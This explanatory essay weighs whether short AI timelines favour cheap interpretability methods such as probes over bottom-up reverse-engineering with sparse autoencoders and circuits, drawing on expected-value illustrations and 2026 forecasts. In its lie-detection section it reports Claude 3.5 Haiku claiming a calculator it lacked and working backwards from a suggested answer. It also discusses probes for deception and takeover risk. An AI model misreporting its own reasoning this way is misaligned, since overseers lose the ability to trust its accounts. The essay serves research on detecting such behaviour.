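# Do short AI timelines favour cheaper interpretability methods?

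## What makes one interpretability method cheap and another costly?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces its outputs, usually by examining the numbers inside it. Language models need explaining because nobody writes their behaviour by hand. Developers design a training process that adjusts a neural network until it performs well. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

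Interpretability researchers disagree about how much time they have. Some argue that transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as an industrial revolution) may arrive before anyone can reverse-engineer a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day). They conclude that interpretability work should move to methods that are cheap and usable now. Whether this follows depends a good deal on what "cheap" means.

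### Weights, activations and four tools

A neural network's weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Its activations are temporary numbers that it computes from each input on the way to an output. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often thousands of entries long.

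Much work on activations rests on the hypothesis that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from this hypothesis. If it is correct, a researcher can tell how strongly a concept is present by measuring how far the activations extend in that concept's direction.

A **probe** is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. A researcher labels a set of texts as having the property or lacking it, runs them through the model, saves the activations from one layer and fits the classifier to the labels. In the simplest version, one of the baselines that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, test, a text of $n$ tokens gets the score

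$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activation list of token $j$ and $w$ is the direction that the fitting has found. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection.

A **steering vector** is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change what the model does. A common method is to run the model on examples that show a trait and examples that lack it, take the difference between the two sets of activations, and add that difference while the model generates text.

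A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** starts without labels and without a chosen concept. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation list $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training penalises both the error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the total strength of the features $f_i$, so that most features stay at zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can name. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and one of the features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures.

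A **circuit** is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) look for circuits by drawing attribution graphs. They replace some of the model's components with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates their computation, and record how features influenced one another on a single prompt. They prune the weak links, group related features by hand, and suppress the groups in the original model to check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the output became "Sacramento".

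### Is the model lying?

Both kinds of work can address the question of whether a model is lying, and they return rather different things.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments that Llama and Qwen models had generated about factual questions. On models with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than chance. Above 7 billion, they reached 70–80% accuracy, and on versions of those models trained to reason at length, they passed 90%. The probes classify each text but don't explain how the deception came about. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that probes detect correlations in the activations, and something that correlates with lying may not cause it.

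The labels account for most of the difference. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case where they fail completely. If every training text comes from a setting in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer and the answer that the task prescribes are identical on every example, so a probe that tracks either one fits the data perfectly. The paper then tested such probes in deceptive settings, where the two answers differ. At the final layer they scored near zero on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, so they had the cases almost exactly backwards. Equally simple probes scored 1.000 when they were fitted to a mixture of truthful and deceptive settings, with a randomised code for expressing the answers.

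Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, a circuit method, to check Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning on a calculation it cannot do directly, the cosine of 23423. In one case the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another case the prompt included an answer that a human claimed to have worked out by hand, and the graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to an intermediate figure that would produce it. Changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning to match. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model doing the computation it described.

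Building the graph required no labelled dataset, and the result is a mechanism that others can test by intervention, but only for one prompt at a time. The researchers also started with a clear guess about what they would find, and they could not rule out computation that the graph missed. Graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

An SAE alone can give something in between. Templeton and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet to "forget" a word, and it replied that it had, although its architecture does not allow this. Just before the reply, a feature associated with internal conflict was active. Turning that feature up to twice its usual maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. To find this with a probe, a researcher would have had to think of looking for "internal conflict" first.

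The word "lying" also means different things in these experiments. The probe separated out arguments that researchers had classed as deceptive, while the graphs revealed written reasoning that misdescribed the computation behind it. Researchers must define lying before they collect any data for a probe, but with a graph they can wait until they interpret the result.

### Four different costs

When people talk about a method's cost, they usually mean compute. Probes use very little of it, because the model already calculates the activations while answering. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes matched prompted Gemini 2.5 models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, though the task was detecting requests for help with cyberattacks rather than lying.

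Bottom-up tools vary widely in how much compute they need. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports SAE training runs that took under an hour on one graphics processor. For transcoders, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives about three hours on an Nvidia H200 chip for a typical single-layer run, and about 140 chip-hours for five sets that each cover every layer of Gemma 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter Google model. Covering more models in more detail takes far more compute. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and filled about 20 pebibytes of disk with saved activations. Templeton and colleagues thought that extracting every feature from every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model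 had, which they called untenable without far more efficient algorithms.

The ranking reverses for **labelled data**. An SAE needs none, and once it exists a researcher can usually find a relevant feature with one or a few well-chosen prompts. A probe may need a purpose-built dataset for each new concept. Templeton and colleagues compared the two by building probe directions from the same handful of examples they had used to find features. They could not interpret any of those directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. They concluded only that probes may be at a disadvantage when examples are scarce. Probes can also be expensive to train for long texts. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts broke down on long ones, and that training directly on long texts cost more than ten times as much.

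**Researcher time** depends on how hard the answer is to guess. Lindsey and colleagues say that the overall picture in a successful graph is usually clear within one to two hours, though validation takes additional time. They compare this with a "guess and probe" strategy, which takes roughly the number of guesses multiplied by the time needed to test each one. That total can be large when the researcher hasn't anticipated the mechanism. Lie detection is a favourable case for probes because the researcher already knows which concept to look for, and most of the labour goes into the dataset.

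**Calendar time** is the wait until a method gives its first trustworthy answer, and the timeline argument depends on it. A well-funded laboratory can buy chips, commission labels and hire staff, but it has less control over a sequence of discoveries in which each step depends on the one before. If the first trustworthy answer comes after transformative AI, a price of a few dollars for each later answer makes little difference to that transition.

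Bottom-up work has advanced quickly but is not yet reliable enough to rule out danger. Anthropic's researchers went from an SAE on a one-layer toy model to one on Claude 3 Sonnet in eight months, and Lindsey and colleagues published their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku ten months after that. But they judged that if they used their methods to look for a problem and found nothing, this would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

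Probes can also need further work after their first answer, which may come within days, though this is less obvious. The backwards lie detector gave answers quickly too, and researchers found the fault only by testing it on deceptive settings. Work on long texts and varied data informed a version of the Gemini probes that Google has put into production. Even so, Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

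### Three distinctions that people run together

For the timeline argument, a method is cheap if it answers one question about a model in days or weeks without a full account of that model. Probes, steering vectors, prompting the model, and reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before a final answer) normally qualify.

In top-down work, researchers start with a concept, such as deception, and look for parts of the network that correspond to it, while in bottom-up work they start with the parts and try to find out what each one does. Sharkey and colleagues call the bottom-up approach reverse engineering and break it into three steps: decompose the network, describe what the components do, and test whether the descriptions are right.

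"Pragmatic" and "ambitious" describe the aim of interpretability work. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has shifted towards what it calls "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems by their importance to safety, trying the simplest method first and measuring progress on proxy tasks. These are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals on future ones. The team believes interpretability can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding. Ambitious interpretability, also called the bottom-up programme, aims to explain a network completely by decomposing it into parts and their interactions.

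The divide between cheap and costly methods only partly matches the one between top-down, pragmatic work and bottom-up, ambitious work. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) defines the agenda partly by its "lightweight" tools, which makes low cost part of the aim. But Google DeepMind's own list of promising work includes SAEs, as a source of hypotheses, and AI agents that would investigate suspicious behaviour and would cost enough to be restricted to rare cases.

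The clearest exception to the pattern is work that reuses existing tools and SAEs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used ready-made SAEs from Gemma Scope and computed its circuits in 10 hours. The whole project used 250 hours of processor time, and nearly all the rest went on steering experiments to check what the features did. Someone who starts with trained SAEs can therefore do bottom-up work with little processor time.

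Automation has further reduced the cost of a graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group features, a step that takes a person one to two hours per graph. This cost about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for a dense one. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups scored as well as the human ones or slightly better on automated tests of interpretability. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the pipeline found the intermediate step in 97. The researchers then ran it on 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia. At $0.05 a graph, annotating them all would cost roughly $50, while doing it by hand would take one person 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or roughly six months to a year of work.

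All of this work used Gemma 2 2B, a small model for which Gemma Scope had already supplied the transcoders. Each transcoder is trained on one model's activations, so anyone who wants a five-cent graph of a new frontier model has to train transcoders for it first. On arithmetic questions, the automatic labels were also too coarse to capture structure that earlier work had established.

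## How does a near deadline count against a slow research programme?

A long wait for the first trustworthy answer does no harm unless something important happens in the meantime. People who argue for cheaper methods think that something probably will. Their case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The bottom-up programme needs many more years to reach maturity, the point at which a method gives trustworthy answers about frontier models.
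2. The deadline will probably come sooner. The deadline is the date by which a method must be in use to affect the outcome, and it may fall before transformative AI arrives.
3. Reverse-engineering that is still unfinished at the deadline is worth little.
4. Cheap methods are worth something now.
5. So the next researcher should work on cheap methods.

Someone can accept all of this and still want the bottom-up programme to continue, because the conclusion is about the marginal researcher, meaning the next person who has to choose. Losing that person may matter much less to a field with a hundred people on reverse-engineering than to a field with none. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that "the marginal interpretability researcher" is more likely to have an impact by working on proxy tasks with modern models. It also describes reverse-engineering as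 one bet among several and denies calling for the work to stop.

### The case from short timelines

On 30 December 2024 Daniel Tan, who had spent six months trying to make progress in mechanistic interpretability, published *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. His reasons have little to do with timelines, and would have counted against the work for him even if transformative AI were fifty years away. He was disappointed that, in his view, the most interesting circuit anyone had found in a language model was still one from 2022, which explains how a small model picks the right name to finish a sentence. He had looked for circuits behind refusals in Gemma 2B and found almost nothing of interest. He also thought the systems that needed explaining were changing, since developers were surrounding their models with tools and other software while mechanistic researchers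 went on studying single networks. And he admitted that he did not enjoy working on fundamental methods.

Tan's post addresses speed through an analogy with medicine. He compares mechanistic work to curing diseases by understanding every gene, and the alternative to testing treatments and seeing which ones help people. He says the second approach often gets results faster but provides less understanding. He calls his version "prosaic interpretability", which means learning about models from empirical observation without first committing to a theory of neural networks. His main examples are experiments on what models can infer from their training data. One commenter objected that these experiments study inputs and outputs and hardly examine a model's internals, and Tan agreed that he had described them badly. The faster alternative to reverse-engineering may therefore not involve looking inside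 the model.

A commenter on Tan's post wrote that mechanistic interpretability is a principled way to understand neural networks deeply, and that it would seem clearly the best approach if timelines were long. But they thought short timelines pretty likely, and guessed that the work could not scale fast enough to give a comprehensive understanding of the largest systems. Their main bet was therefore on less principled, higher-level approaches. Tan agreed that short timelines were the crux.

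This argument depends almost entirely on the deadline, because the commenter would make the opposite choice if the date moved. The commenter conceded that it was plausible that automated mechanistic work would scale rapidly within a few years, but didn't find this probable enough to make it the best thing to work on. The commenter also hoped that higher-level approaches might give principled ones more time to mature. If they do, some of the value of the faster work comes from helping the slower programme.

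Jan Betley regards changes of research direction as normal, but he thinks short timelines leave time for only a few of them. In *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability*, which he describes as a rough list by someone without much direct experience of the field, he recalls that many people once expected SAEs to make mechanistic interpretability easy. About a year later, Google DeepMind gave them lower priority. Betley also doubts that superintelligent AI will run on today's architecture, the transformer. If it doesn't, established methods may stop working when there is too little time left to develop new ones.

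One reply to Betley was that transformers have changed little in seven years and that companies have spent heavily on hardware designed for them. A new architecture would also threaten quicker methods, and Betley sees no guarantee that probes and steering vectors will keep working on more efficient systems. But it would probably set slow research back further. If a probe stops working, a team can often train another in days or weeks, provided the new system still represents the concept in a readable way, while replacing a method for decomposing networks may mean repeating years of research.

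### An illustration with three possible deadlines

Some invented numbers help to show how much work the deadline does in this argument. They are an illustration and do not estimate anything.

Suppose that work on cheaper methods is worth 1 unit whatever happens. The bottom-up programme is worth 10 units if it is mature by the deadline, and nothing otherwise. It has a 30% chance of ever succeeding. If it succeeds, it is equally likely to mature in each of research-years 5 to 14. A research-year is the progress the field now makes in one calendar year.

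The deadline is 3, 8 or 15 years away. A programme that is going to succeed cannot be mature after three years. After eight years, four of its ten possible maturity dates (years 5 to 8) have passed, so the chance that it is mature is 0.4. After fifteen years the chance is 1. If researchers knew the deadline, the programme would therefore be worth 0, 1.2 or 3 units, and they would choose cheap work only if the deadline were three years away.

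They don't know it, so they have to weight each case by its probability. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% on the three deadlines, the expected value of the bottom-up programme is

$$10 \times 0.3 \times (0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 1) = 0.96$$

which is slightly less than the 1 unit from cheap work. With probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, it is

$$10 \times 0.3 \times (0.2 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1) = 1.86$$

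and the bottom-up programme wins easily.

The first result is close even though three years is by far the most likely deadline. A researcher who planned only for that deadline would compare 1 with 0, because all of the slow programme's 0.96 comes from the two later deadlines. When a mature programme would be worth ten times as much, the choice therefore depends on how much probability remains on the later deadlines, as well as on the belief that the deadline is probably near.

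The table starts from the 50/30/20 case and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Bottom-up programme | Cheap work |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Probabilities become 20/30/50 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| Chance of ever succeeding is 35% | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Chance of ever succeeding is 10% | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Mature programme is worth 12 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Every deadline is one year later | 1.05 | 1.00 |
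| A change of direction costs the programme two years | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Unfinished programme is worth 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Cheap work is worth nothing at the 15-year deadline | 0.96 | 0.80 |

These figures illustrate Betley's point about changes of direction. Losing two years reduces the programme's value by a quarter in the 50/30/20 case. In the 20/30/50 case, it reduces the value by about 18%, from 1.86 to 1.53, and the programme is still worth more than the cheaper methods.

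Small changes to several other inputs reverse the ranking of the two options. It reverses if the chance of success rises from 30% to just over 31%, or if the value of a mature programme rises from 10 to about 10.4. Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, so a researcher whose beliefs resemble the 50/30/20 case should treat the two options as tied. Anyone who is confident that one option is better must be starting from noticeably different numbers.

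### Which premise does each critic reject?

**The programme needs many more years.** Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, thinks the pessimists underrate the pace of progress. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he reports that his group can now explain simple behaviours with circuits orders of magnitude simpler than the 2022 circuit Tan had in mind, though it does this by training new, more interpretable models. He expects a lot more progress in the next few years, but he gives no date for maturity and allows that full understanding of neural networks may not be possible. His defence of the work rests at least as much on how valuable success would be, which in the illustration means arguing for more than 10 units.

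Others think the programme will succeed in time because AI systems will do much of the research. Tan heard this argument from Logan Riggs and called it very optimistic.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, instead blames the field's lack of insight on a flawed foundational assumption. If this is right, the deadline hardly matters. If the programme had only a 10% chance of ever succeeding, it would be worth 0.62 even in the 20/30/50 case, and cheaper work would be worth more under both sets of probabilities. A researcher who abandons reverse-engineering for this reason should not return to it when timelines lengthen, while the commenter under Tan's post should.

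**The deadline will probably come sooner.** A commenter under Gao's post thinks ambitious work could still succeed in time, partly because timelines are "plausibly more than a few years". The commenter also suggests that a promising research agenda should mean one that could lead somewhere with ten years of effort, plus perhaps a lot of AI labour. Such work may look very limited today.

Google DeepMind's team relies only partly on short timelines. It puts enough probability on AGI within two to five years to place particular value on work that becomes useful in that window. But it says it would favour tight feedback loops even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes that research with regular empirical tests makes faster progress per unit of effort. People can accept or reject that reasoning whatever date they expect for AGI. The reasoning also leaves room for reverse-engineering,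 provided that researchers judge it by its results on tasks.

**Unfinished work is of little use.** Betley gives the best reason to believe this. He says interpretability results so far show that something exists, such as a feature that is active on a particular statement about horses. Safety may require a claim about all cases, such as a way to decide whether any given statement is about horses. If only the second kind of result is useful, a programme that is 80% complete may have produced very little of use.

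People who replied to Betley disputed the standard. One argued that doctors use drugs successfully without knowing how most of them work, and that researchers could likewise build confidence in interpretability tools by deliberately making misaligned models and checking whether the tools find the problem. Another agreed that guarantees seemed unachievable, but thought this was true of every method because neural networks are too complex. The sceptic who opens *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue, saw no use for the work at the time, but even he accepts that methods can start far from useful and become useful as they slowly grow more powerful.

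In the 50/30/20 case, unfinished work has to be worth only about 0.044 units, less than a twentieth as much as cheap work, for the bottom-up programme to match the cheap option. This assumes that the programme leaves something useful behind even if it could never have matured. If only a programme that was on its way to success leaves something useful, the figure is about 0.2. Both figures are low because the two options were nearly tied before unfinished work was counted. With probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% on the three deadlines, the programme's finished value falls to 0.33, and unfinished work would have to be worth about 0.69 units, or more than two thirds as much as cheap work. So partial progress can quite easily make up for a moderately near deadline, but someone who is nearly sure of a three-year deadline needs much better evidence that half-built tools are useful to choose the programme.

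Gao does not deny that cheap methods are worth something now, but he expects their value to run out. He argues that many pragmatic approaches will definitely break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough. He would rather gain knowledge that carries over to AGI, since it will probably look very different from current models. The last row of the table shows that if cheap work done today is useless against the most distant deadline, it falls behind the bottom-up programme even without any improvement in that programme. A near deadline weakens Gao's objection, because the models that matter will then be more like the ones researchers can study now.

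### Amodei's alternative: speed up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that interpretability is in a race against time and still wants more people to work on it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, he describes a long-term goal of giving frontier models something like a brain scan that would very likely find tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other problems. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5–10 years (2030–2035) on the field's current trajectory. But he also writes that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

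On those dates, powerful AI could arrive at least three years before the tools meant to check it. Amodei also set Anthropic the goal of being able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, about three years before the earliest date he forecast for those tools.

Amodei urged academics, independent researchers and neuroscientists to join interpretability research, and encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. Someone who accepted the whole argument from timelines would instead conclude from these dates that the next researcher should work on cheap methods. Amodei had an interest in making his appeal, since Anthropic was hiring for its interpretability team and planned to use the research commercially. But he also gave reasons that count against specific parts of the argument.

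He argues that unfinished work still has value. The race is not "an all-or-nothing matter", he writes, because every advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. He cites an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This suggests that unfinished tools were already somewhat useful in 2025, but it doesn't show how well those teams would have done without them.

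Amodei also thinks people can change the two dates. More researchers would bring maturity forward. In the 50/30/20 case, a field that moved one eighth faster would fit nine research-years into eight calendar years, raising the programme's value from 0.96 to 1.05. Export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead over China, and they could use some of that lead to make interpretability more solid before building truly powerful AI. Amodei believed that a lead of even one or two years might decide whether the brain scan essentially works when it is needed. Two extra years on every deadline would raise the programme's value in the illustration to 1.29.

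In that essay he still called the technology's progress inexorable and was quite sceptical that even companies in democratic countries could slow down to address risks. But in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, and that interpretability was among the areas that would benefit. In November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

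Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, dated 1 December 2026, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He is writing about aligning superintelligent AI in general, but the length of the delay matters a good deal to a slow research programme. In the illustration, adding one year to every deadline makes bottom-up work barely more valuable than cheap work, while adding five years raises its value to 2.01, roughly double that of cheap work. A researcher who expects governments to secure a long slowdown therefore has much less reason to abandon reverse-engineering for lack of time.

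### What does one more researcher change?

The illustration compares whole programmes, but the argument's conclusion is about one person's choice, and the two can come apart.

Suppose that extra researchers bring the bottom-up programme forward by a year. Its value rises from 0.96 to 1.05 in the 50/30/20 case, and from 1.86 to 1.95 in the 20/30/50 case. The gain is 0.09 in both cases, although the programme is worth almost twice as much in the second. Finishing a year earlier makes no difference if the deadline is three years away, because the programme will miss it anyway, or if it is fifteen years away, because a programme that can succeed will have done so by then. The gain comes entirely from the eight-year deadline, which has a 30% probability in both cases. Longer timelines can therefore make the programme much more valuable without giving the next researcher any more reason to speed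 it up.

The result is different if the extra researchers make success more likely. Each additional percentage point in the chance of success adds 0.032 units in the 50/30/20 case and 0.062 in the 20/30/50 case. So the date matters more to someone with a new idea about how to decompose networks than to someone who would speed up an existing project.

None of these figures measures how much the same people would add by working on cheaper methods, where the most useful projects may already have staff. For this reason, some people on both sides prefer to support several approaches. One commenter on Gao's post was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches. Another, on Tan's post, argued for a portfolio because nobody knows which research will reduce catastrophic risk. That commenter considered mechanistic work a really important part of the portfolio, especially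 work that researchers can automate.

Tan wanted the people working on automated interpretability to carry on, but he wrote that anyone not already heavily invested in pushing mechanistic interpretability probably shouldn't invest more.

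## Which arrival date should researchers plan for?

The illustration used invented probabilities. A researcher who wants real ones has to choose among forecasts that differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters are predicting when different events will happen.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, splits the path to transformative AI into milestones. One is the "automated coder", which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone about a year and a half earlier. Eli Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*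 (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines again, this time slightly.

By November the group was focusing on two harder milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather have AIs alone do its research than the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new forecasts for both.

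The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) about AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the institute's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this definition with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 but doesn't define it, so there is no clear way to score the prediction. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks about a weaker and a stronger form of general AI.

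| Forecaster | Forecast made in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | August | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| AI Futures Project | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
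| Metaculus | July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May | AGI | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May | AGI | Median 2050 |

Two of these groups give conditional dates. The institute's medians apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so a researcher who expects governments or companies to slow it should plan on somewhat later dates.

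The November forecasts changed a lot, with Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moving from about 2030 to 2027. The main reason was a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how much Anthropic's own models speed up its research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

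The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, although it thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Outsiders also can't check all of METR's evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which a sceptic would most want to see. In a later post, *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%.

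In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks the fast forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI systems complete much shorter tasks in real work than those forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than forecast.

Forecasters who expect slow progress have a poor recent record, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to put less weight on the institute's medians of 2047 and 2050, but not a decisive one, because a forecaster can misjudge 18 months of progress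 and still be right that the last steps will take decades.

### Why a median is not enough

A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, his 10th percentile was 2027, and his 90th percentile was after 2050.

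The shape of such a distribution can change which work a researcher should choose, even if the median stays the same. Suppose two forecasts both have a median deadline of eight years. One gives the deadlines of 3, 8 and 15 years probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45%, and the other gives them 45%, 50% and 5%. In the illustration, the bottom-up programme is worth 1.47 units on the first forecast and 0.75 on the second, while cheap work is worth 1 on both. Someone who planned only for the median would value the programme at 1.2 and choose it in either case, which would be a mistake on the second forecast.

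The distance between two medians also doesn't show how much the disagreement matters. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's predictions were not converging as their dates drew nearer. Lifland replied that a one-year difference has larger implications when the dates are very close than when they are about ten years away. That seems right for most plans, but a slow research programme can be an exception. The bottom-up programme in the illustration cannot mature before its fifth year, so it gains nothing when a known deadline moves from one year to two, but it gains 0.3 units when the deadline moves from eight years to nine.

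### Leverage

Two researchers can agree on how likely each arrival date is and still disagree about which to plan for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, separates a timeline's probability from its leverage, which is how much a given effort changes the outcome if that timeline is correct. A researcher who cares about results should weight each timeline by its probability times its leverage.

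One argument for giving short timelines extra weight is that fewer people will have worked on the problem before transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in two years, most of the people who could help are already working on AI safety, and each makes up a large share of the workforce. If it arrives in fifteen years, governments, philanthropists and companies will have had time to join in.

Another reason is that short timelines are probably riskier, so there is more risk for a researcher to remove. Forethought agrees that they are riskier, largely because it expects capabilities to rise faster once AI research is automated. The most viable defences use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones, and these work less well when the stronger models improve rapidly. But Forethought also thinks short timelines could reduce risk in one way. If superintelligent AI comes soon, it is more likely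 to come from models like today's, which may be unusually easy to align because developers train them on human text.

The remaining reason is that if little time is left, the dangerous systems will probably look much like current ones. This similarity is also why a near deadline weakens Leo Gao's objection to cheap methods, so in the illustration it should raise the value of cheap work at the three-year deadline. A researcher who also used it to give that deadline more weight would count it twice.

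### Forethought's objections

Forethought compares worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It breaks the value of work against AI takeover into two factors:

$$\text{value of the work} = \text{reduction in takeover risk} \times \text{value of the future without takeover}$$

People who assume that short timelines have more leverage often consider only the first factor. Even within that factor, some considerations favour longer timelines. Money, researchers and knowledge all accumulate. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be about two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. A slower transition might also give people time to use many roughly human-level AIs as researchers while they can still control them.

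But the rest of the world would have more time too. Other institutions would probably take on much of the work, leaving less risk to remove. On balance, Forethought thinks people can probably reduce risk more on short timelines, though how much more depends on whether they contribute labour or money.

The second factor is how good the future would be if a takeover were prevented, since preventing one achieves more if that future is good. A later transition would probably be slower, giving institutions more warning, and people would understand the problems better by then. But it would also give authoritarian governments, particularly China's, a better chance of controlling the technology, and would add years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could happen first.

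Two of the note's contributors, Mia and Will, roughly estimated how good the future would be for different arrival dates, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future. Each multiplied the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining. Mia got 0.21 for arrival in 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while Will got 0.044 and 0.068. Most of the gap between them comes from the chance of giving power to people with good enough values, which Mia put at 57% for 2027 and Will at 16%. Both rated 2045 lower than 2035, mainly because of the growing influence of authoritarian governments.

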